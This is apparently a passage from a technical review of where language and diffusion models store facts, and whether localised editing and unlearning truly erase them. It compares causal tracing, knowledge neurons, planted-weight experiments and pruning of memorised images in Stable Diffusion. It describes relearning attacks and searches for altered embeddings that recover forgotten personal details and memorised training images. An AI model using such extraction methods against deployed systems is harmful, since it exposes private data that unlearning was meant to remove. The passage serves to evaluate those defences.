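It is still unclear whether any middle layer could store any fact. Meng and colleagues cite a 2021 study of the language model BERT, by Zhao and colleagues, as evidence that reordering layers does little harm. Hase and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that arbitrary swaps do great harm. If so, it would be surprising that a fact could enter the residual stream at any layer.

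Tracing has been more useful for choosing which token to edit at than for choosing the layer. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) compared ordinary language models with models that fill in masked words in any order. Traces in both kinds pointed to early-to-middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject, and edits at that token worked best. But the best layers for editing only partly matched the traced ones, so Park and Jo chose their layers by trying them.

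Other researchers still use traces to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026) edits the six adjacent layers with the largest total tracing effect, although in Qwen3-8B the peak effect moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after the model learned to follow instructions. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) uses gradients instead.

### Neurons that can replace one another

Some researchers have looked for facts in single neurons instead of whole layers. A "knowledge neuron" is an MLP neuron with a high attribution score for a fact. To compute the score, the researcher raises the neuron's activation from a baseline to its normal value in small steps and adds up the gradients of the right answer's probability at each step.

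Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, found that different knowledge neurons could apparently support the same fact. They borrowed the term "degenerate" from biology, where it describes different structures that can do the same job. They searched for degenerate neurons in two multilingual models, m-BERT and m-GPT, as follows:

1. Find the knowledge neurons for a fact, such as that Dodoma is the capital of Tanzania.
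2. Switch off each neuron alone, and keep those whose loss lowers the answer's probability by no more than a low threshold.
3. Switch off the remaining neurons two at a time, and record a pair as degenerate if the probability falls by more than a high threshold.

A full search would test every subset of the neurons, and the number of subsets doubles with each extra neuron, so they tested only pairs. They also warn that a degenerate neuron, though redundant for one fact, may help to store others, so deleting it could leave the model's knowledge of Tanzania's capital intact but damage something else.

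The test can also select neurons that do not hold the same information. Suppose the probability of "Dodoma" is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where the score m is −2 plus 5 from each of two neurons. With both neurons on, the probability is almost 100 per cent. Switching off either one lowers it only to 95 per cent, but switching off both lowers it to 12 per cent. The test could record this pair as degenerate, although the neurons only add to a score that was higher than necessary.

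A year later, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, allowed groups of neurons of any size. They defined the distance between two neurons in adjacent layers as the inverse of the weight connecting them, then gradually raised the distance within which neurons counted as a cluster. They kept the clusters that remained clusters over a wide range of distances and could each express the fact on their own.

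In GPT-2, switching off some but not all of a fact's clusters lowered the answer's probability by 9.32 per cent of its original value on average. Switching off all of them lowered it by 55.60 per cent, as one would expect if several groups of neurons can each support the fact. In the same comparison, switching off both neurons in a pair from the 2023 method lowered the probability by only 0.9 per cent.

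Partial suppression causes only a small loss partly because Chen and colleagues kept only clusters that could express the fact alone. The large loss from full suppression is better evidence, though full suppression still leaves over 40 per cent of the original probability. The distance measure is also questionable. Neurons in different MLP layers interact through the residual stream, which also carries other signals, so a single connection weight describes their relationship only roughly.

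In *The Knowledge Microscope*, the same group (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) later argued that superposition makes single neurons a poor place to look for facts. They instead used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. In Google's Gemma-2 2B, switching off the selected features of the MLP activations lowered the answer's probability by 73 per cent, against 45 per cent for knowledge neurons. For Gemma-2 9B, the figures were 78 and 43 per cent. A fact that looks scattered across neurons may therefore be represented more compactly by features, which suggests entanglement as well as redundancy.

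### Can researchers locate skills but not facts?

In *Capability Localization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that individual facts cannot be localised at all. They took 1,000 facts from CounterFact, worded each in five ways, and applied three localisation methods to every version in GPT-J. They reasoned that a method that finds where a fact is stored should select much the same parts of the model for each wording. The paper gives conflicting figures for how much each method's selections overlapped, but none is above 37.3 per cent.

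This overlap is lower than we would expect if each fact had one fixed location, but it is far above chance. GPT-J has about 459,000 MLP neurons, and the knowledge-neuron method selected about 15 per prompt. Two random sets of that size would share a neuron only about once in 2,000 comparisons. The overlap suggests that the method detects something related to the fact, along with much that depends on the wording.

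Huang and colleagues' comparison with random neurons is more damaging. Doubling the activations of the selected neurons made the right answer more likely for 85.1 per cent of prompts, compared with 72.3 per cent for random neurons. Setting the selected neurons to zero made the answer less likely for 72.4 per cent of prompts, compared with 82.6 per cent for random ones. These figures reflect only the direction of each change, so the selected neurons could still have had larger effects. But the direction alone gives no good reason to prefer them to random neurons.

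Huang and colleagues then looked for neurons that matter across a dataset. They averaged each neuron's attribution score over many examples and kept the neurons with scores far from the mean, which they call commonality neurons. They report an overlap of 96.42 per cent on the GSM8K mathematics problems. After comparing several datasets, they concluded that these neurons support capabilities such as mathematics.

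Averaging may explain some of the contrast with facts. A score averaged over many examples varies less than a score from one prompt, so the neurons it selects would overlap more even if skills and facts were equally localised. Mathematics problems also share features such as digits and a common format, which could increase the overlap. A fairer comparison would average each fact's scores over many wordings before measuring the overlap.

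### Editing where the model looks the fact up

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that localisation can help. Guo and colleagues distinguish two stages of recall. First, some MLP layers look up a fact about the subject and add it to the residual stream, and then later components extract the fact and turn it into an answer. They suspected that methods that measure only effects on the output, including causal tracing, tend to select the extraction stage. Editing that stage could leave the fact available to any other components that can turn it into an answer.

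They tested this in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, using 1,567 athletes who each played one of three sports. To find the lookup layers, they trained linear probes to read the athlete's sport from the activations after each layer, and chose the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. They then fine-tuned only those layers to give 16 or 64 athletes a false sport, while training on the other athletes and on ordinary text. For comparison, they edited about the same number of weights in components chosen by causal tracing or at random, and fine-tuned the whole model.

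Edits to the lookup layers transferred much better to a different question format. Guo and colleagues trained the models to complete a sentence about each athlete, then asked for the sport in a multiple-choice question. Models with edited lookup layers chose the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than any of the others.

They also retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested it on the other half. Models edited by causal tracing recovered up to 63 per cent of the old answers, but those with edited lookup layers recovered only about 20 per cent. Guessing among three sports would be right about a third of the time, so the lower figure may mean that the models were still giving the false answers. That would show that the edit lasted, but not that the models had lost the true answers.

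Linear probes gave a similar result. They could still recover the true sport of nearly every edited athlete at some early layer in models edited by causal tracing, but much less often in models whose lookup layers were edited. This test somewhat favours the lookup-layer edits, because Guo and colleagues had used probes to choose those layers. The multiple-choice and relearning tests don't have that problem.

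The advantage was less clear in other tasks. For example, when Guo and colleagues changed the sport of every basketball player, most choices of components worked about equally well. The relearning test was also uninformative there, because a model could infer the remaining answers from a few examples. On CounterFact, edits to the lookup layers carried over best to multiple-choice questions, but relearning did not restore the old answers, whichever components were edited. The evidence that lookup edits resist relearning therefore comes from one task with three possible answers.

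### How concentrated knowledge is in larger models

An editor who finds the right weights may still damage other knowledge stored in them. Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models*, measured this risk in 20 open models, using questions about 525 people, places, events and other subjects from Wikipedia. For each subject, they ranked the value vectors in every MLP layer after the fifth by how differently their neurons responded to questions about that subject and about others. They then switched off the top 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 per cent and calculated

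specialisation = |G − S| / G₀

G is the model's accuracy on unrelated questions after the change, S is its accuracy on questions about the chosen subject, and G₀ is its general accuracy before the change. They averaged the result over the five amounts. A high score means the vectors mattered much more for the chosen subject than for the others.

Across the 20 models, this score had a correlation of 0.92 with accuracy on the questions. It also rose with model size within the Qwen1.5 family.

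| Parameters | Accuracy (%) | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 61 | 0.019 |
| 1.8 billion | 61 | 0.044 |
| 4 billion | 73 | 0.075 |
| 7 billion | 75 | 0.121 |
| 14 billion | 82 | 0.184 |

Some of the correlation with accuracy is built into the score, because a model with low accuracy on a subject has little accuracy to lose. This effect is too small to explain the trend in the table. With four possible answers, guessing gives 25 per cent accuracy, so the highest possible score rises only from roughly 0.59 for the smallest model to 0.70 for the largest, while the measured score rose almost tenfold.

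Specialisation also appeared late in training. In OLMo-2 7B, it stayed below 0.1 until about step 510,000, well after accuracy had begun to improve, and then rose. In two models that Hong and colleagues examined more closely, specialisation was higher for popular subjects than for obscure ones. That would make obscure facts harder to remove cleanly, and privacy requests may often concern people who appear in few documents.

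Two models were trained further on ten subjects to test whether specialisation helps a model. Updating only the value vectors that responded most to a subject raised LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy from 60 to 67 per cent. Updating all the vectors gave 63 per cent, and updating a random set gave 58 per cent. This is modest support for a causal link, because there were only ten subjects and the results varied widely.

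Even the highest score in the table falls far short of showing that each subject has a separate place in the model. Hong and colleagues switched off at least a tenth of the vectors in most layers, and in the largest Qwen1.5 model the extra loss of accuracy on the chosen subject averaged only 18 per cent of the model's original accuracy. The score also measures how far the chosen vectors serve other subjects (entanglement), not whether the remaining vectors hold another copy (redundancy).

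### Is the disagreement about redundancy?

Hase and colleagues mostly address a different question from Guo and colleagues, although their results seem the most opposed. Hase and colleagues asked whether causal tracing predicts where an edit will change the output, while Guo and colleagues asked whether editing the lookup stage also changes what the model can express by other routes. The two groups agree about causal tracing, since Guo and colleagues found that edits guided by it were often no better than fine-tuning the whole model.

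Redundancy could still affect whether a fact can be removed, even though it doesn't explain why edits succeed in so many layers. Guo and colleagues edited several lookup layers together, so their results don't show whether the model stores each athlete's sport once or in every layer of that range. To test this, an experimenter could edit the lookup layers one at a time and then together, checking after each edit whether the old answer was still available in other formats. A harder problem is that nobody knows where training stored these facts, so researchers have had to judge every proposed location by what happens when they interfere with it.

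## Two experiments in which the storage location was known

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACUNA* that it is circular to grade localisation methods against the weights that another such method picks out as holding a fact. A good grade shows only that the two methods agree, and they could agree because they make the same mistake. For example, two methods that both follow gradients might choose the same weights whether or not those weights hold the fact.

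An experimenter can avoid the circularity by choosing which weights will store a fact before the model learns it. Training then changes only those weights, so the experimenter knows where the information is stored. In two experiments, researchers planted information this way and then tried to remove it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, found that unlearning worked no better on the weights that stored the information than on randomly chosen weights. Boglioni and colleagues found that a method given the storage location removed the information more thoroughly than the other methods they tested.

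### Planting a sentence in chosen neurons

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, had already used planted text to test localisation methods. They took 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and four language models whose training data came from before then. For each sentence, they chose 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent of a model's value vectors at random and trained only those until the model could recite the sentence. They then used five localisation methods to look for the neurons those vectors belonged to.

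All five methods did far better than chance. The best, Hard Concrete, is adapted from pruning. It learns an almost on-or-off switch for every neuron and searches for a small set that still lets the model recite the sentence. When a sentence was stored in 0.1 per cent of the neurons of Pythia-6.9B, Hard Concrete found 46 per cent of them if it could select that same number of neurons, and 82 per cent if it could select five times as many. The attribution score behind "knowledge neurons" found 29 and 40 per cent under the same two limits.

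Some of the misses may not be mistakes, because a model may not need every neuron that the training changed. Chang and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the methods did better when the training changed fewer neurons.

They also tested passages that the models had memorised during ordinary pretraining, whose true location is unknown. Switching off the 0.5 per cent of neurons that Hard Concrete selected for a passage in Pythia-6.9B lowered accuracy on that passage by 57.7 percentage points and on other memorised passages by 14.7 points. In GPT-2 XL, removing one postal address often damaged others. Either the method can't separate related passages, or the model stores them in shared neurons.

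Chang and colleagues switched neurons off rather than retraining them because switching off a neuron can change a model in only one way, so it removes a passage only if the neuron was contributing to it. Gradient training has much more freedom and might remove the passage even when applied to the wrong neurons. Chang and colleagues did not use their planted sentences to test this, but Lee and colleagues tested it in a very similar experiment.

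### Unlearning in the true region and in a random one

Lee and colleagues tested unlearning in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo-2 7B using TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, and treated 10 per cent of it as the forget set. They first used three existing localisation methods, each to select 10 per cent of the value vectors, and confined unlearning to those. In both models, choosing 10 per cent of the value vectors at random gave a better balance between forgetting and retention than any of the three methods.

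That result has two possible explanations. The location may not matter, or the methods may have chosen badly. To tell these apart, Lee and colleagues planted the forget set themselves:

1. They trained a model on the retain set, letting every weight change. This model had never seen the forget set, so it is the ideal result of unlearning.
2. They chose a random 10 per cent of its value vectors and trained only those on the forget set. This is the true region.
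3. They chose another random 10 per cent from the remaining value vectors. Starting from the model in step 2, they ran unlearning once in the true region and once in this random region, with everything else frozen.

They repeated the comparison with four unlearning objectives:

- WGA lowers the probability of the forget answers, with more weight on tokens that the model predicts confidently.
- NPO also lowers their probability, but measures it against a frozen copy of the original model and eases off as the two move apart.
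- DPO trains the model to prefer a reply such as "I don't know" to the original answer.
- RMU pushes the model's internal state at one layer towards a fixed random direction when the input comes from the forget set.

The main score uses extraction strength, the share of an answer that a model can complete correctly once it is given the beginning. A model that needs the first three tokens of a ten-token answer to get the rest right has an extraction strength of 0.7. Stronger unlearning usually does more harm to performance on the retain set, so comparing methods at a single stopping point can mislead. Lee and colleagues therefore blended the original and unlearned weights in 21 proportions, plotted forgetting against retention for each blend, and measured the area under the curve, where a larger area is better.

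| Objective | Llama, true region | Llama, random region | OLMo, true region | OLMo, random region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

The true region did better than the random one in four of the eight comparisons, and in five of eight when forgetting was measured at the point where the model's general usefulness had fallen to 95 per cent of its original level. None of these differences was statistically significant (all 16 p-values were above 0.3). With only five random draws per comparison, this doesn't prove that the regions are equal, but any advantage must be small, because the average gap in area between them was never more than 0.018, while the choice of objective changed the area by more than 0.1. A repeat with NPO on synthetic personal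 records gave 0.482 for the true region and 0.473 for the random one.

### Repairing a layer from the wrong place

Lee and colleagues suspected that their objectives were too indirect for the right location to help. The objectives push the model away from certain answers without specifying what each layer should compute instead. So in Llama they tried a more direct objective, which trained the MLP output of every layer to match that of the same layer in the ideal model from step 1. Random regions could reproduce those outputs about as well as the true region.

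This is less surprising given that an MLP layer adds up its value vectors, each scaled by its neuron's activation. Suppose training on the forget set added 3 to one number in a value vector in the true region, and that the neuron's activation on a forget question is 2. The layer's output is then 6 too high in that position. Subtracting 4 from the same position in another value vector, whose neuron has an activation of 1.5, lowers the output by 6 and cancels the error.

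On a differently worded question, the two activations might be 1 and 1.5. The planted change then adds 3 and the correction subtracts 6, so the output is 3 too low. Removing the original 3 from the true region would be right for every input, but a correction elsewhere works only if the two neurons respond in the same proportion. However, each Llama layer has about 1,400 neurons in the random region, and training can apparently combine them well enough to keep such errors small on the questions Lee and colleagues asked.

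The design also shows, as the scores can't, that unlearning in the random region is suppression when judged by the weights, like the edit that cancelled the output of the four-weight network. Step 2 changed only the true region, so copying those value vectors back from the model in step 1 would recreate the ideal model exactly. No change to the random region can do this, because it leaves in place everything that training on the forget set stored in the true region.

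Unlearning in the true region may have erased the knowledge, but the experiment doesn't show that it did. None of the four objectives is designed to restore the old weights, and many other settings of the same value vectors would also stop the model from answering. Lee and colleagues conclude that effective unlearning doesn't depend on changing one fixed set of weights. Their evidence supports this for the model's outputs, but they did not run a relearning test.

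### Personal details in scattered weights

Boglioni and colleagues planted the personal details of invented people in two models, OLMo-2 1B and OLMo-3 7B. They divided 1,200 profiles into six groups and gave each group its own random 5 per cent of the eligible weights, scattered individually through the attention and MLP matrices of every block except the last two. When a training text was about someone in a group, a gradient mask blocked changes to all weights outside that group's share. The mixture's 4.3 billion tokens of ordinary text could change every weight.

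Because each group was stored in so few weights, the models memorised fewer details than models trained without masks. With only 1 or 2 per cent of the weights per group, they memorised too few to be useful. Boglioni and colleagues kept only profiles that the finished models could recall. They assigned three groups to the forget set and three to the retain set, so the details to remove and the details to keep were in different weights.

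They then compared four removal methods:

- AlphaEdit is a descendant of ROME. It edits MLP matrices in a few early-to-middle layers, and allows only changes that should leave the facts to be kept undisturbed.
- MemFlex uses gradients to find parts of the network where the forget and retain sets call for different changes, and trains only those parts.
- SimNPO is a version of NPO that needs no frozen copy of the model. It can change any weight. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) ranked it best of eight unlearning methods.
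- OracleGrad starts from the true list of forget-set weights and changes nothing else. It raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set.

Boglioni and colleagues measured localisation precision by scoring each weight on how unlearning had changed it. Their scoring rules included how far the weight had moved and how much of the planted change the method had reversed. Precision is the probability that a randomly chosen weight in the forget set's region scores higher than a randomly chosen one outside it. This is the AUC that Gong and colleagues used to rank backup heads, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Boglioni and colleagues report each method's best result under any scoring rule, which if anything overstates the methods' precision.

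The table gives their results for email addresses. The token columns show how much of each correct answer the model still predicted after unlearning.

| Model | Method | Precision | Forget tokens correct (%) | Retain tokens correct (%) | Change in MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2 | 58.8 | +0.1 |
| 1B | MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8 | 98.0 | −1.5 |
| 1B | SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7 | 100.0 | −1.8 |
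| 1B | OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.2 |
| 7B | AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 37.1 | 69.2 | +0.2 |
| 7B | MemFlex | 0.500 | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.5 |
| 7B | SimNPO | 0.512 | 9.8 | 100.0 | −28.8 |
| 7B | OracleGrad | 0.911 | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.5 |

OracleGrad's precision is high by design, since it can't change any weight outside the forget set's region. Its precision is probably below 1 because some of the weights it could change hardly moved. SimNPO's precision of 0.515 is more informative, because SimNPO removed most of the answers in the 1B model even though its changes were barely concentrated in the weights that training had used to store them.

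Precision measures how selective a method is, not how much it erases. A method that changed every weight by the same amount would score 0.5 on distance moved, even if it destroyed all the planted details along with everything else. High precision also doesn't guarantee erasure, as the edit to the four-weight network shows.

The choice of forget and retain sets also made the task easier. Some methods did badly when both sets contained the same kind of detail, so Boglioni and colleagues always used different kinds, such as driver's licence numbers to forget and email addresses to keep. A model that stopped giving out any licence numbers at all would pass this test.

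### Which details came back

Boglioni and colleagues then tried to recover the details. They trained each unlearned model to answer questions about other invented people, who were in neither the forget set nor the retain set. They prompted the model 200 times for each of 100 forgotten profiles, and counted a profile as leaked if the correct detail appeared at least once. The extra training contained none of the forgotten details, so a leaked detail either had survived unlearning or was a lucky guess.

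For email addresses, AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked large parts of the forget set. SimNPO leaked less, and OracleGrad leaked the least. Boglioni and colleagues take this as a sign that precise unlearning erases information and doesn't just conceal it.

The results for numerical details fit less well. For phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO was as resistant as OracleGrad, despite its low precision. In the 7B model, MemFlex leaked no phone numbers at all, although its precision was 0.500. So the advantage of knowing the location was clearest for email addresses, which Boglioni and colleagues chose as one of the more predictable kinds of detail. If a model can sometimes guess an address from a person's name, 200 attempts give it many chances to do so. Running the same prompts on a model not trained on the profiles would show how many of the leaks were guesses.

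SimNPO's resistance in the 7B model may partly result from damage to the model. The model lost between 25 and 31 points on MMLU under SimNPO, depending on which kind of detail was being removed, but never more than 1.5 under OracleGrad. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) shows how such damage can look like robustness. It reports a relearning attack on versions of Llama 3.1 8B from which researchers had tried to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. Two versions that had changed mainly on the target topics regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy, while versions whose general behaviour had already collapsed regained little. The SimNPO model had not collapsed completely, since it still gave the retained details perfectly, but a fair comparison would need one with less damage.

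SimNPO may also have leaked more just because it had suppressed less before the attack. At that point, the 1B model treated with SimNPO still predicted 17.7 per cent of the tokens in the forgotten email addresses, compared with 1.6 per cent for OracleGrad. For driver's licences, where both methods had brought the figure below 1 per cent, they were equally resistant to the attack.

The MemFlex results are evidence that this is not the whole explanation. In the 7B model, MemFlex matched OracleGrad's 1.6 per cent on email addresses before the attack, yet Boglioni and colleagues describe it as highly susceptible to resurfacing on this kind of detail. The results also make it harder to attribute resistance to precision, because MemFlex and SimNPO had almost the same precision scores but SimNPO was much more resistant. Something other than precision must account for most of that difference.

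### Comparing the two experiments

| | Lee and colleagues | Boglioni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of storage | Whole value vectors | Individual weights in attention and MLP matrices |
| Share holding the forget set | 10% of value vectors | 15% of eligible weights |
| How the knowledge went in | Fine-tuning on questions and answers | Continued pretraining on articles, posts, questions and ordinary text |
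| Where the retained facts went | Any weight, including the true region | A separate 15% of eligible weights |
| What differs between conditions | The region only | The region, the objective and the training settings |
| Test after further training | None | Training on other people's details |

The most important difference is in the controls. Lee and colleagues kept the objective fixed and changed only the region, so any difference in their scores would have been due to location. Boglioni and colleagues did not run OracleGrad's objective on a random 15 per cent of the weights, or on all of them. OracleGrad and SimNPO use different objectives and different weights, so either difference could explain why OracleGrad leaked less.

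The objective probably matters. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) compared several objectives under the same relearning attack, and NPO ended with the lowest extraction strength with either of two update rules.

The two designs also differed in how much knowing the true region could help. In Lee and colleagues' models, the retain set had trained every weight, so the true region held part of what unlearning was supposed to protect, and changing it was no safer than changing a random region of the same size. In LACUNA, the retained profiles have their own reserved weights, so confining an edit to the forget set's region protects those profiles. Ordinary models are probably closer to Lee and colleagues' models, because nothing in ordinary training keeps other knowledge out of the weights that store a fact.

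Neither arrangement closely resembles ordinary training. Lee and colleagues say it is unclear whether their result would hold for a model that learned the forget set with all its weights free to change, and Boglioni and colleagues accept that memories in an ordinary model may not be very localised. Even in the planted models, the experimenters know only which weights changed. The model's ability to answer also depends on the frozen weights, which still have to recognise a name and pass the answer on. This is one reason an edit outside the chosen region can stop the answer.

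Earlier results are mixed. Habbati and colleagues found that the choice of weights in image classifiers made no useful difference even to the activations, which supports Lee and colleagues. Guo and colleagues found that lookup-layer edits resisted relearning, which supports Boglioni and colleagues. In both earlier studies, the researchers had to infer the storage location.

### How both results could hold

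The results are compatible if changing any of many regions can suppress an answer, but only changing the region that stores it can erase it. Lee and colleagues measured outputs, where suppression and erasure look the same. Boglioni and colleagues also trained the models further, which can expose the difference.

For the weights themselves, half of this idea follows from Lee and colleagues' design. Unlearning in their random region can't be erasure, because the planted changes are still in the true region. It is unclear whether someone who has only the unlearned model and doesn't know which weights to reset could use those changes. Further training might disturb the correction in the random region before it disturbs the planted changes, and the answers would return. The email results fit this, but the numerical results don't, unless the attack was too weak to disturb the correction. Boglioni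 and colleagues raise a similar doubt about the 7B model, which was much less prone to leaks than the 1B model across the different kinds of detail.

It is also untested whether unlearning in the region that stores the concept removes more of it than unlearning elsewhere. It may not, because a standard objective can suppress an answer by changing some of the region's weights and leaving the rest unchanged.

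An experiment to test both halves could start from the planted model in Lee and colleagues' step 2 and compare four models:

- the planted model after unlearning in the true region
- the planted model after unlearning in a random region of the same size
- the planted model after unlearning with every value vector free to change
- the model from step 1, which never saw the forget set.

The experimenter would need to unlearn all three models with the same objective and stop each at the same level of forgetting and retention. Otherwise a difference in recovery might only reflect how far unlearning had gone, as it may have for SimNPO and OracleGrad.

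Every model would then go through the same further training, with all weights free to change. Published relearning tests already include most of this procedure. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes one in which each unlearned model trains on the same number of forget examples for 64 steps at the same learning rate. Its recovery score runs from 0, if the probability of the original answers hasn't changed since unlearning, to 1, if it has fully returned to its original level. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) trains on 80 per cent of the forget set and tests on the other 20 per cent, so the model isn't trained on the answers used in the test. With TOFU, it would make sense to divide the forget set by author, because facts about one invented author reveal little about another.

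The model from step 1 shows how well a network can do on the held-out questions with no memory of them. In *Spectral Unlearning*, this baseline is a model trained only on the retain set, and its extraction strength stays low throughout relearning. The experimenter should also train all four models on a new set of invented authors. If the unlearned models learn those faster too, they kept a general readiness to answer such questions rather than the forgotten facts. A test such as MMLU would show whether a model resists relearning only because it is damaged.

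If location matters for erasure, the model edited in the random region should recover many of the held-out answers, and the model edited in the true region should do little better than the one never trained on them. If both recover the answers equally well, standard objectives only suppress knowledge even when they act in the right place, and better localisation won't help until the objectives improve. If neither recovers them, whatever remains in the true region does not help this attack, and an engineer could reasonably choose the region that is easiest to edit. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) already treats evidence about where knowledge is stored as only one factor in choosing where to intervene.

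LACUNA's missing control would take less compute to add. Boglioni and colleagues have released their models and masks, so another team could run OracleGrad's objective on a random 15 per cent of the weights outside the forget set's region and repeat the attack without new pretraining.

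## Memorised images in text-to-image models

Some of the email addresses that Boglioni and colleagues recovered may have been lucky guesses. A model is very unlikely to produce a close copy of a particular photograph by chance, so memorised images make it easier to tell whether a removal worked. In Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image model, switching off a few neurons stops many memorised images from appearing. Most of these images come back if the text input is changed, even though the model's weights stay the same.

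### From a prompt to an image

A diffusion model learns to predict random noise that has been added to training images. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and, at each of about 50 steps, predicts the noise and removes some of it. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image, stored as 16,384 numbers, which a separate network expands into pixels.

A text encoder turns the prompt into a text embedding of 59,136 numbers, which enters the noise predictor through cross-attention layers at every step. Each cross-attention layer contains a value layer, which multiplies each token's part of the embedding by a weight matrix. At each position in the image, the cross-attention layer adds up the results, giving more weight to the tokens that matter most there. Other layers process the image itself.

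A text-to-image model normally produces different images from the same prompt when the starting noise changes. For some captions from its training data, it produces nearly the same training image every time, which researchers call verbatim memorisation. In template memorisation, it reproduces only part of a training image, such as the background. *TACO* (2026) lists duplicate training images and very specific captions among the causes.

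### A few neurons for each image

Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, looked for the neurons responsible for 500 memorised captions in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They searched the value layers, where each neuron is one output of the weight matrix. To measure memorisation, they ran the first denoising step from ten different samples of noise. If the model changed the noise in much the same way each time, it was probably heading for a memorised image. Their method, NeMo, has three steps:

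1. Switch off the neurons whose activations on the caption are furthest from normal. Lower the cut-off, and add the most active neurons in each layer, until the measure falls to a level typical of ordinary captions.
2. Switch these neurons back on one layer at a time. If the measure stays low, drop that layer's neurons from the list.
3. Do the same for each remaining neuron.

NeMo typically found 4 neurons for a verbatim image and 21 for a template. For 28 verbatim images, it found just one neuron. Switching off the selected neurons lowered the typical similarity between verbatim images and their originals from 0.83 to 0.09, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it only to 0.80. General image quality barely changed, even with 750 neurons switched off.

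These counts are the number of neurons an editor has to switch off to block a caption, which may be far fewer than the number involved. If an image needs two neurons, step 3 drops the first from the list, because the image stays blocked while the second is off. Hintersdorf and colleagues note that the neurons they found trigger the copying, while other parts of the network carry it out. Some neurons served many captions. Two in the first value layer accounted for 17 per cent of the verbatim captions, and one of them was associated with pictures of people.

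### The images come back

In *Finding Dori*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) later tested whether pruning had removed the images. They left the pruned model's weights unchanged and searched for altered text embeddings that would make it produce a given training image. They tested NeMo and a version of Wanda, a pruning method designed for language models, that deleted 1 per cent of the weights in a later part of the cross-attention blocks. They counted an image as copied if the closest of ten attempts had a similarity to the original above 0.7.

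The table covers 112 verbatim-memorised images in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 32 in version 2.0. The fine-tuning rows show the team's proposed remedy.

| Model | Treatment | Copied with the original caption (%) | Copied with an altered embedding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | NeMo | 20 | 99 |
| 1.4 | Wanda | 0 | 73 |
| 1.4 | Fine-tuning | 0 | 2 |
| 2.0 | NeMo | 6 | 100 |
| 2.0 | Wanda | 0 | 53 |
| 2.0 | Fine-tuning | 0 | 6 |

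Repeating NeMo did not help. After five rounds of finding altered embeddings and pruning the neurons they relied on, new embeddings still recovered 99 per cent of the images. Heavier pruning with Wanda did work, but it reduced image quality. Deleting 5 per cent of the weights left 8 per cent of the images recoverable, and deleting 10 per cent left only 1 per cent. At 10 per cent, a standard measure of image quality, on which lower is better, had risen from 14.4 to 37.3. Pictures from reworded versions of the memorised captions were also worse, which suggests that the deleted weights helped to represent ordinary things in those pictures, such as a woman's face.

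The altered embeddings do not correspond to any words. When Kowalczuk and colleagues searched for actual prompts instead, they recovered none of the images. Pruning may therefore be good enough when users can only type prompts. *Unconsciously Forget* (2025) also reports that pruning a small part of a model largely prevents copying. For an open model, that claim needs to hold for altered embeddings as well as captions.

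### Could the altered input have supplied the image?

An embedding has more than three times as many numbers as the compressed image, so in principle it could encode the whole image. A search of 1,000 steps was long enough for Kowalczuk and colleagues to find embeddings that made the unpruned model reproduce all 100 ordinary photographs they tried, none of which it had memorised.

They therefore limited the search to 50 steps in their main tests. Within that limit, the model reproduced only 2 per cent of non-memorised images, compared with 73 per cent of memorised images after Wanda and 99 per cent after NeMo. After NeMo, one step was enough for 73 per cent of the memorised images. Even images that the model had generated from ordinary captions took about 200 steps to reproduce reliably, so a model's ability to generate an image does not make it this easy to reproduce. When the researchers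 kept the embeddings unusually small, the model still reproduced memorised images within 50 steps, while others took 10,000.

As another control, the same 50-step search on the fine-tuned model recovered only 2 per cent of the same images, so the search evidently depends on something that pruning leaves in the weights and fine-tuning removes or blocks.

The case is weaker for template images. After pruning with NeMo, altered embeddings reproduced the foreground of 35 per cent of them, whereas the original captions had done so for only 14 per cent in the unpruned model. Either the model had stored more of these images than their captions could reproduce, or the search for altered embeddings created part of the match.

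### Several copies or several routes?

Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude that memorisation is not local, partly because the triggers for an image are so varied. Starting from 100 random embeddings, they found 100 triggers for a single image. On average, the triggers were further apart than the random starting points or the embeddings of 100 unrelated captions.

Each trigger stayed close to its starting point, so the triggers were scattered largely because the starting points were. Their scatter is therefore weak evidence about where the weights store the image. The results do show that an input that reproduces the image is never far from the starting point.

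In the layers that NeMo and Wanda prune, activations also varied about as much between triggers for this one image as between captions for different memorised images. The two methods selected different weights for different triggers. In the first value layer, the sets of neurons that NeMo chose for two triggers overlapped by about 60 per cent, no more than the sets for two different images. Overlap was higher in other layers, partly because NeMo often selected no neurons there, and two empty sets counted as perfect agreement.

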